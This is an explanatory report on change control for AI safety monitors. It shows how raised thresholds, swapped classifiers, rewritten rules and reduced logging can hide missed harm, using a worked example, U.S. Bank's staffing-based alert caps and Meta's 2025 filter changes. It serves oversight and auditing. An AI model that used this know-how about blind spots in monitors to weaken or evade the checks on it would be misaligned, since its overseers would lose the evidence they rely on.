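# Change control for monitoring thresholds, logging and content filters in deployed AI systems

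## How a changed threshold alters what a monitor shows

Companies monitor AI systems after launch by running classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, logging both, and paying people to read whatever the software flags as suspicious. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a deployed system as monitoring. They argue that operators need it because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real use.

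Operators can adjust nearly every part of a monitoring system, often within minutes and without touching the model. They can raise the score at which a filter blocks a request, replace a classifier, rewrite a rule or stop recording some of the traffic. Change control requires a recorded request, test and approval before anyone alters a setting, and a way to restore the old value. Software teams have long applied it to code. There is a further reason to apply it to monitors: their settings also determine the evidence for judging the change. If an operator makes a filter less sensitive, the number of alerts falls whether or not there is less harm.

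### One request, from prompt to reviewer

When a user types a question into a chat assistant, an input filter may examine it first. A content filter is the set of rules and classifiers that decides what a system may receive or return. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a request, output or event is to be of a given kind, such as harmful. The threshold is the score or count at which the system blocks, flags or escalates. Large operators run many classifiers at once. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes networks on which hundreds of classifiers, one per group of policies, give each post a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold for each classifier that triggers an action.

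A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" still has a threshold, and an operator who installs it accepts that threshold without setting it. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters adapted to a local language, notes that classifiers built from language models give a one-word verdict at a fixed decision threshold. It recovers a graded score from the probability that the model assigns to that word.

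Operators choose separately what the system does with a request above the threshold. It can refuse the request, send it to a less capable model (a fallback), or let it through and only record it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, builds its filter rules from two parts, a selection of traffic and an action such as "block", "log" or "skip", so a one-word edit can change a rule from blocking traffic to only logging it.

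If the request passes the input filter, the model answers and an output filter checks the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production design in which both filters check against the same boundary of what the assistant is for. That boundary adapts to production observations and new security knowledge, so the standard for blocking is designed to change over time. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that returns separate scores for the user's input and the generated output. When a developer streams an answer to the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete. The developer decides whether to hold the text back until then, and that choice is another setting.

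The system also writes some record of the exchange to a log. Logging coverage is the share of a system's activity that the operator records and can examine later. It depends on which products and servers send records, what those records include and how long the operator keeps them. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in the field. An alert is an item flagged for review because it crossed a threshold, which may be a single score or a count, such as five flagged requests from one account in an hour. Human reviewers work through a queue of alerts in an order and within a time limit that the operator also chooses.

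Another easily overlooked setting is what the system does when a classifier returns nothing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used reasoning models as safety monitors and capped the tokens (word fragments) that each could spend on a verdict. At a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Their hidden reasoning had used up the allowance, and the surrounding software treated the empty reply as a default score. With o3, half of the benign prompts received a valid score at a cap of about 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed a cap of about 117 to reach the same proportion. An operator who set the cap between those figures to save money would have a monitor that worked on most simple benign requests but failed on most of these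 attacks. Leong cautions that the comparison covers one model and does not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of prompt length.

### A million conversations a day

A monitor's catch rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful.

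A hypothetical chat service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, its classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The operator then raises the threshold to 0.8, at which the classifier catches 60% of the harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Over the same period, harmful conversations rise to 1,500 a day for unrelated reasons.

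| Per day | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| True alerts | 900 | 900 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | 999 |
| All alerts | 5,895 | 1,899 |
| Precision | 15% | 47% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 100 | 600 |

Harm has grown by half and the amount that gets past the monitor has grown sixfold, but to reviewers the change looks like a success. Alerts have dropped by about 68%, almost half of the remaining alerts are real, up from fewer than one in six, and the number of confirmed cases has not changed. The missed harm, in the last row of the table, matters most, but a dashboard built on alerts cannot show it because nobody has looked at those conversations.

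Either change alone would have shifted the number of true alerts. If the operator had raised the threshold while harm stayed at 1,000 conversations, the monitor would have missed 400 of them and true alerts would have fallen to 600, which someone might have noticed. If harm had risen to 1,500 under the old threshold, the monitor would have missed 150 and true alerts would have risen to 1,350, which someone would certainly have noticed. Together, the two changes leave true alerts at 900, so the one figure people tend to trust stays the same.

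True alerts equal harmful conversations multiplied by the catch rate, so dividing true alerts by the catch rate gives the number of harmful conversations: 900 ÷ 0.90 = 1,000 before the change and 900 ÷ 0.60 = 1,500 after it. The catch rate has to be the one for the setting in force. An analyst who kept dividing by 0.90 after the change would get 1,000 both times and wrongly report no change in harmful conversations.

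Where nobody reviews the alerts, there is no count of true ones to divide, and the false ones have to come out by arithmetic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the standard correction, which comes from medical screening. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) had earlier used the same formula on deceptive reviews. With *a* for the share of items flagged, *r* for the catch rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

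$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

At the old threshold this gives (0.005895 − 0.005) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005), or 0.1%, which is right. But the formula is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the true rate were 0.6% and the analyst still believed it was 0.5%, the estimate would be about 2,100 harmful conversations instead of 1,000. Applying the old rates to the new alert count gives a negative number of harmful conversations, so the analyst can at least see that something has changed. Dobi and colleagues note that the false positive rate matters more than the catch rate when violations are this rare: at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flagged items false.

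Interpreting what the monitor shows therefore depends on knowing the catch rate, which is hard to measure. Measuring it requires finding harmful items that the monitor missed, for instance by reviewing a sample of the items it did not flag (below-threshold sampling). *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) shows that rarer harms require larger samples. In the invented service, about one unflagged conversation in 9,900 is harmful before the change and one in 1,660 after it, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would more likely than not contain no harmful ones in either case.

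The catch rate at a given threshold also depends on the type of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of harmful content, but only 54% of malicious instructions planted where an AI agent would encounter them. It wrongly blocked similar shares of harmless items in the two tests, 9% and 10% respectively. In the example, if the 500 additional harmful conversations were of a new type that the classifier catches 30% of the time, there would be 750 true alerts at the new threshold, and dividing by 0.60 would give 1,250 harmful conversations instead of 1,500. A catch rate can also fall over time. Leong observes that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which typically do not arrive in real time in production.

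Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence without relying on alerts. At Pinterest, the image-sharing site, they draw a daily random sample from everything that users viewed, weighted towards items with high risk scores, and then correct for the weighting. They label the sample with a language model that plays no part in enforcement, and check its labels against human judgement. Because the estimate does not depend on what the enforcement system flagged, it stays comparable when enforcement thresholds change. They report that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, let them detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence, so a 50% rise like the one in the example would be hard to miss. The method is expensive for a smaller operator, and it requires permission to read a random sample of users' activity, which is easier to ask for on an image-sharing site than in private chats.

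### Four kinds of change

Raising the threshold can change these figures even when users behave exactly as before. An operator can also change them by altering the classifier without changing the threshold, the filter's written rules, or the logging coverage. Each of these changes shows up differently in the monitoring data.

Changing the threshold changes which conversations are flagged, but not their scores. If the threshold rises above 0.7, a conversation that scores 0.7 is no longer flagged. Any statistic tuned to the old threshold is then no longer reliable. For example, *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, used a threshold of 0.425 because precision and recall were both 63% there. At that threshold, wrongly flagged comments balanced missed attacks, so the number of flags was a fair estimate of the number of attacks. At any other threshold, the two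 errors don't cancel out and the count is wrong.

If a classifier changes while its threshold stays at 0.5, a score of 0.5 no longer means the same thing. OpenAI warns its moderation customers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, introduced a classifier with scores calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. A developer who moved to it and kept an old threshold would have had no reason to expect the same catch rate. Cloudflare's bot-detection model similarly scores every request, and customers use the scores to decide which bots to allow. In May 2026 a fault at Cloudflare made two bot-detection rules match traffic unexpectedly, and Cloudflare (2026) told customers that they might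 have seen more flagged requests as a result. A customer watching only the count could have mistaken the increase for an attack.

Statistical tools can detect some of these changes. Leong compared a sliding window of recent scores with a frozen reference set and detected about 87% of the shifts built into the experiment. Such a detector would register many classifier updates but miss a raised threshold, because raising the threshold doesn't change the scores. The detector also has its own alarm threshold, and on mixed production traffic its false alarms increased 5.4-fold unless the operator recalibrated it.

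A change to the written rules can alter what counts as harm. If the policy team exempts fiction and reviewers follow the new policy, confirmed cases and measured prevalence both fall. Dividing by the catch rate does not correct for this, because the estimate now measures a different quantity. To prevent what they call "silent metric shifts", Dobi and colleagues keep a version number for every policy and prompt, require expert review before either changes, and periodically relabel old samples under new definitions.

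A change in logging coverage is the least conspicuous of the four. If alerts come from the log and the operator stops recording a random half of the traffic, the example at threshold 0.5 yields 450 true alerts and about 2,500 false ones. Precision stays at 15%, so the classifier appears to perform as before and harm appears to have halved. In practice, the unrecorded half would probably be one product, region or type of activity rather than a random sample, and the error is worse if harm is concentrated there. A missing record can also look like a clean one. For example, OpenAI's service returns a score of 0 for text-only categories when a developer submits only an image.

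### Why release procedures miss them

Companies that ship software usually have careful procedures for releasing it, but changes to settings can bypass them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how this happened at the company. New software versions went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if anything looked wrong. Configuration changes, which alter the values that the same software runs on, skipped these steps and went to the whole network within seconds. One such change, an automatic update to the bot classifier, caused failures for about two hours and ten minutes on November 18, 2025. Another, made hurriedly to a security tool to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability, interrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes on December 5.

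The same gap exists in AI systems and is probably wider. A new model prompts a review, but none of the four changes produces a new model. The threshold may sit in a configuration file, the classifier may belong to an outside supplier, the rules to a policy team, and the logs to whoever pays for storage. None of the people making these changes has to think of them as releases.

Cloudflare announced in 2026 that most of its internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with health monitoring and automatic reversal, including data files and control flags like those behind the two outages. This is a sensible model to copy, but health monitoring alone would let a threshold that is set too high through at every stage. Cloudflare's failures were easy to notice because websites went down, whereas a threshold set too high causes no errors, blocks fewer people and shortens the queue. The rollout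 checks would also have to measure the catch rate, for example with a fixed test set, which is the same group of inputs sent to a filter repeatedly to reveal changes in its behaviour.

### The cost of a threshold set too low

Operators can have good reason to raise a threshold when reviewers cannot read every alert. At 0.5, the reviewers in the example open between six and seven alerts for each real one. Suppose they can read 1,899 alerts a day and the number of harmful conversations is the original 1,000. If they choose at random from the 5,895 alerts that arrive, they will find about 290 harmful conversations. At 0.8, the monitor catches fewer harmful conversations, but only about 1,600 alerts arrive, so reviewers read them all and find 600, about twice as many as before. Sorting the queue by score would remove most of this advantage, since reviewers would read the highest-scoring alerts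 first whatever the threshold. Rao and colleagues report the broader worry that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems at all.

False positives also affect users. If the filter blocks instead of flagging, the setting of 0.5 turns away 4,995 harmless conversations a day. The people most affected are those with a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous subject. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier, used without training for the task, that wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions containing high-risk words, such as whether a certain kind of political post is a crime under a given article of the law. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that false positives can substantially degrade the service and raise its maintenance costs.

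How low a threshold can be set depends on what happens after content is flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a study of Reddit, deliberately used a low threshold so that it would miss very few violations. Only about one in five flagged comments were violations, which was acceptable because people checked every flagged comment afterwards. The same ratio would be unacceptable in a filter that blocks automatically.

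With a given classifier, then, the operator trades missed harm against false alerts and cannot reduce both. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, turn the trade into a procedure: state the highest false alarm rate that is tolerable, then use labelled examples to find the most sensitive threshold that respects it. One version of their rule requires

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

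where *R̂* is the false alarm rate observed on *n* labelled harmless examples and *ε* is the tolerated rate. For a tolerance of 0.1% that means at least 999 examples, and with so few, not one false alarm among them. They also found that the threshold can only do so much. A classifier trained for the specific task caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset, while Llama Guard stayed below 80% on another.

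The guarantee lasts only as long as live traffic resembles the labelled examples. When attackers adapt, new users arrive or a supplier updates the classifier, the operator has to recalibrate and move the threshold, sometimes quickly. The operator in the example may have had good reasons for going from 0.5 to 0.8. A change record states who changed what, when and why, the old and new values, and the tested effect. It would let others check the operator's reasons and divide the number of true alerts by the right catch rate to estimate how many harmful conversations took place. Without it, they would see 900 true alerts both before and after the change and could not tell that the number of harmful conversations had risen by half.

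## U.S. Bank: alert limits set by staffing

Banks had to match the number of alerts to the staff available to review them well before AI companies did. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Large banks handle too many transactions for people to read, so software scores them or checks them against rules, and investigators review what it flags. These systems have thresholds, alerts and queues like those around an AI model, and US authorities have for years punished banks that run them badly.

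The case of U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest bank, is unusually well documented. In February 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring a charge but suspend it while the company meets certain conditions. The company accepted the accuracy of a long U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts that quotes internal memos and emails. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) covers much of the same conduct.

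### Fewer alerts at a growing bank

In 2004 the bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring package, which it came to use for two kinds of detection. One, called the Security Blanket, scored each transaction every month by how unusual it was for that customer. The other, called Queries, was a set of 22 rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. On the vendor's advice, the bank configured the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every transaction above a chosen score. The number was 1,500 in 2004, and by 2009 the bank had cut it to 500 despite having grown. It also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

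When the number of alerts is fixed, the threshold changes with the transactions' scores. If suspicious transactions double, the software still passes on the top 500, and the lowest score among them rises. Unlike in the million-conversation example, where true alerts stayed level by coincidence, U.S. Bank fixed the total, so nobody could have learned from the Security Blanket's alert count whether money laundering was increasing.

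The bank based the caps on how many investigators it had, which was 25 to 30 for much of the period and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank acknowledged in documents from as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the limits and that this was a risk. In memoranda recording cuts to the Security Blanket, the bank usually gave a different reason, that investigators would do better to work on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. The bank also capped the busiest Queries, however, which undermines that argument. The minutes of the meetings about those caps include no reason for them.

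Other settings removed alerts less visibly. If a Query had flagged an account in the past 90 days, the system generated no new alert on it, no matter how suspicious the later activity was or whether the first alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. For wire transfers, the bank did not limit how many alerts the software generated, but chose which ones to review. In June 2013 the software flagged over 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

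A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610, but the old staffing limit still determined its level. Anyone who saw only the new settings would have thought the bank had moved from a quota to a risk-based threshold. To prevent that mistake, a change record would have had to include how the bank chose the thresholds. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

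### Sampling just below the limit

The bank used below-threshold sampling to check what its limits were missing. How well this works depends on which cases reviewers sample. In the million-conversation example, a random sample finds only about one harmful conversation in 10,000 before the change and six after it. Reviewers can do much better by reading only the conversations that scored between 0.5 and 0.8, which the old threshold would have flagged and the new one does not. After the change, the unflagged conversations divide as follows.

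| Score | Unflagged conversations | Harmful | Harmful per 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4,444 | 450 | 10 |
| Below 0.5 | 993,657 | 150 | 0.015 |
| All unflagged | 998,101 | 600 | 0.06 |

A sample of 100 conversations from the band contains about ten harmful ones. A random sample would need about 16,600 conversations to include as many. But the band holds only 450 of the 600 harmful conversations that the monitor misses, so reviewers who sample only the band will miss the other 150. They would also miss a new kind of harm to which the classifier gives low scores. Sampling the band shows an operator what it would gain by lowering the threshold, but estimating the total harm requires a sample drawn from all the unflagged conversations.

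From at least 2007, U.S. Bank staff took a small monthly sample of items that missed the alert limit by less than 10%, and investigators reviewed them as if they were ordinary alerts. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 (36%) had led to suspicious activity reports. Although the sample was small, if it was random it puts the true rate between about a quarter and a half. The officer then in charge of anti-money-laundering wrongly gave the sample's rate as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should be reviewing more.

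The results had worsened by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests reported that the rate had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year on the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. At that rate, half of the additional alerts that investigators opened would have produced a report, which is a strong case for lowering the limit. The tests covered only four Queries and the items nearest the limit, so they don't show that half of everything the bank left unread was suspicious. The rate was presumably lower further below the limit, but the bank never sampled there.

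### Ending the tests

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers found in this way would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this explanation admitted that it came from a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. It also did not account for how long the others' activity would go unreviewed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to address. The author of the minutes left this out partly because he knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

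The bank had many of the outward forms of change control, including a committee, minutes, memoranda and a validation of SearchSpace twice a year. But one employee managed SearchSpace, ran the below-threshold tests, prepared the minutes and wrote the validation. The OCC had recommended an independent validation as early as 2008. The employee asked a colleague to sign off on the one he had written, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean vouching for anything. He also remarked that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

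For reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that showed monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. Bank officials did not disclose that staffing had determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the new compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the limits as manipulation of the system's output. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to the limits. The practice came to light in 2014, after the OCC assigned a new examiner who had worked at the bank.

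### The look-back and the penalties

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank re-examined 1.7 billion account transactions, along with smaller sets of money transfers and cash deliveries, to see what it had missed. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million.

FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, or 72%, to the suppression of alerts. Those reports covered more than $318 million of transactions. Another 431 concerned money transfers that the bank handled for Western Union. SearchSpace did not cover transfers by people without an account at the bank, so no threshold change could have caught them. The remaining 162 concerned high-risk customers and a cash-handling service. Each look-back covered only six-month periods, while the caps lasted for years, so the full number of missed reports is unknown. A consultant who sampled 68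 accounts below the 2013 limits could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

The settlements cost U.S. Bancorp $613 million in total, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The announced penalties add up to more because the agencies gave credit for one another's penalties. The company agreed to forfeit $528 million but could deduct a $75 million OCC penalty, leaving $453 million (U.S. Bancorp, 2018). FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the forfeiture. The Federal Reserve added $15 million, as BankBeat's *U.S. Bancorp fined for BSA/AML risk management lapses* reports. The criminal settlement also covered the bank's failure to report a payday lender, Scott Tucker, so only part of the money relates to alert limits.

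FinCEN later penalised Michael LaFontaine, the former chief compliance officer, personally. It accused him of ignoring the warnings in 2009 and 2010 about thin staffing and the test results. The bank's chief executive said the bank accepted responsibility for its past deficiencies, the Star Tribune reported. By the time of the settlement, the bank had replaced SearchSpace and spent more than $200 million on its programme. It employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

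### New York's ban, proposed and withdrawn

By then the New York State Department of Financial Services had written something close to a change-control rule for these systems in its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually known as Part 504. It took effect in January 2017 and applies to New York-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and check cashers. U.S. Bank has a national charter, so the rule would not have covered it.

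Part 504 requires an institution to document its detection rules and thresholds and the assumptions behind them. It must test the programme before and after implementation, and keep analysing whether the thresholds are still relevant. It also needs policies to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited" (codified text on Justia). By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must submit a finding that the programme complies, to the best of their knowledge. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

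The first draft, published in December 2015, went further by prohibiting any change made to avoid or minimise the filing of suspicious activity reports, or made because an institution lacked the resources to review its alerts. This is almost exactly what U.S. Bank had done. Institutions objected that the ban would also stop them from refining their systems to remove false alerts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule Imposing Enhanced*. ETA, the payments industry's trade association, argued in its *Letter to New York Department of Financial Services re Proposed Rules* (2016) that the draft might keep firms from adjusting their programmes as their risks changed.

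The department replaced the ban with a requirement that an institution document anything it has identified as needing material improvement, along with its plans to fix it, and make the documents available for inspection. The department also dropped a warning that an officer who filed a false certification might face criminal penalties.

The objection had some merit, because nearly every improvement in precision reduces the number of alerts, and some reduce the number of reports. A ban that depends on motive is also hard to enforce when the institution records its own motives. But as the U.S. Bank case shows, the replacement is weak because the duty begins when an institution identifies a problem, so an institution that looks less closely has less to document. The requirement to keep analysing thresholds limits this weakness, but it does not specify below-threshold sampling, the test that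 U.S. Bank abandoned.

### The banks' case for tuning

Banks say that most alerts are false and that adjusting thresholds to reduce them is ordinary good practice. The U.S. Bank look-back lends this some support, since it produced about one report for every 11 alerts even though the bank was searching activity it had wrongly neglected. A report can cover several alerts, so more than one in 11 alerts may have been useful, but investigators probably still spent most of their time on innocent customers. In The Clearing House's *A More Effective AML Regime Puts Flexibility First* (2026), two banking associations argue that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does.

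US officials have been moving towards this view. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for changes that would "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks" (quoted in Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, 2026). A year later FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would give banks discretion to direct resources towards higher-risk areas. It would also require federal banking regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank's programme. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by September 10, 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advised banks on how to prepare for one.

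The OCC has also loosened its guidance on models. In April 2026 it rescinded a 2021 statement on how banks should manage the risks of their anti-money-laundering models. The replacement, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it considers them new and quickly changing.

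None of this would clearly have excused U.S. Bank. Under the FinCEN proposal, a bank that consistently fails to carry out its controls for lack of resources would still have a material failure, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). But a shortage of staff is hard to tell from a decision about priorities. U.S. Bank's memoranda described its cuts as a way to focus investigators on more productive work, which is roughly what the proposal would encourage. The below-threshold tests provided evidence that this explanation was incomplete. A bank can defend a limit, whatever its motive, if nearly all the items just below it are innocent. If half of those items lead to reports, the explanation in the memo matters much less.

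### How far the comparison with AI filters goes

An AI operator with too few reviewers has the same options as U.S. Bank. It can cap the queue, raise the threshold, suppress repeat alerts from one account or leave alerts unread, and each makes the workload look manageable. It can also sample activity just below the threshold with little effort. The separation of duties that U.S. Bank lacked would be just as useful to an AI operator, because a higher threshold means less work for the team that has to clear the queue.

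U.S. Bank's software examined transactions after they had taken place, so a false alert mainly wasted an investigator's time, whereas a false flag from an AI content filter can turn a user away. Part 504 sets separate requirements for monitoring past transactions and for filters that stop payments prohibited by sanctions. Those filters are the better comparison for an AI system that refuses requests, although they mostly match names against a list, which is a narrower task than judging a conversation. A refusal also gives an attacker some information about where the threshold is, so the attacker can reword the request and try again.

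Staffing is a weaker excuse for an AI operator than for the bank, because a language model can do much of the first reading, as Pinterest's prevalence measurements show. But serious harm may be so rare in a chat service that reviewing even the band below the threshold would turn up few cases. The 10% in the example is an assumption, and the bank's rates of 30% to 80% can't be used to predict what an AI company would find.

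The bank also had a legal duty to report and a regulator entitled to examine its records, and it still had the old transactions when the OCC ordered it to review them again. An AI operator that deletes conversations after 30 days could not review the past six months, even if it later found a problem with its threshold.

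## Meta: requiring more confidence before automatic removal

U.S. Bank concealed from its regulator why it limited alerts, whereas Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publicly announced a comparable change to its content filters and then reported the results. Meta's figures show that the change had a downside, but not how large it was.

### What Meta changed

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's filters, which had been scanning for any policy violation, would now focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. They would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to report a post before acting. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) says that automated systems kept searching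 for content involving terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For teenagers, Meta would still automatically hide other harmful content, such as bullying.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company made this change. Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked to improve them, and gave other classifiers additional signals. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. In the same month, it rewrote its hateful conduct policy to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender.

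Thresholds, classifiers and written rules therefore all changed at about the same time, which makes it hard to attribute later changes in the figures to any one of them. Meta's reports give the direction of the threshold change and the reason for it, but not the old and new values, which a proper change record would contain. Publishing those values could help people evade the filters, which is an argument for keeping them private but not for withholding them from an auditor.

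### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

Meta said it made the change because it had been removing too many innocent posts. It removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals, excluding those made against large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes.

Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. This benefited the people whose posts stayed up, but it doesn't show that the filters had become better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong, so a company can halve its mistakes by removing half as much with the same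 error rate.

According to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta took down 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better guide to their quality. Meta estimates it by having people check a sample of removed items against its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is at the favourable end of the estimate for December 2024. That estimate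 and the 2026 figures may not cover the same kinds of removal, and neither is specific to the United States. If the US error rate fell from 15% to 10% and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by only a third. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to fall by more than 60%.

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is less informative, because a filter can lower it simply by removing less. Precision has a similar weakness, since it can rise while a filter misses more harm, as in the million-conversation example.

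### Counting what people saw

Removal counts have the same defect as the alert counts in the million-conversation example. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* points out that an increase in hate speech takedowns could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Bugs can also change the count. In the first quarter of 2025, a bug reduced Facebook's removals for organised hate while removals in other areas were falling by design.

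Another common figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta reported a rate of over 97% but preferred prevalence as a measure, acknowledging that the proactive rate could not show what the company was missing.

Meta's version of prevalence counts views instead of posts. Meta takes a sample of views from across Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers label the content in each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. For some violations Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find more of them, for example in Groups rather than the main feed. An estimate from such a sample has to weight each part of the service by its share of all views:

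$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h \frac{v_h}{n_h}$$

Here *W* is the share of all views that took place in part *h* of the service, *n* is the number of views sampled there and *v* is the number of those that showed violating content. Without the weights, a heavily sampled part of the service would distort the total.

Like Pinterest's measure, Meta's remains valid when the threshold changes. If a filter with a higher threshold leaves up a post that it would once have removed, the removal count falls. But people keep seeing the post and each view may be sampled, so prevalence rises. Prevalence also includes views from before a post was removed, which matters when a company waits for user reports, since someone has to see a post before reporting it.

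This kind of prevalence measures the harm that reaches people, so it depends on how much harmful content users post and how much the filter stops. In the million-conversation example, it would show the sixfold increase in missed harm, but not how much of the increase came from the threshold.

### Violent content on Facebook, 2024 to 2026

Meta described prevalence as steady in most areas throughout the period. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the enforcement report for the first half of 2026.

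| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

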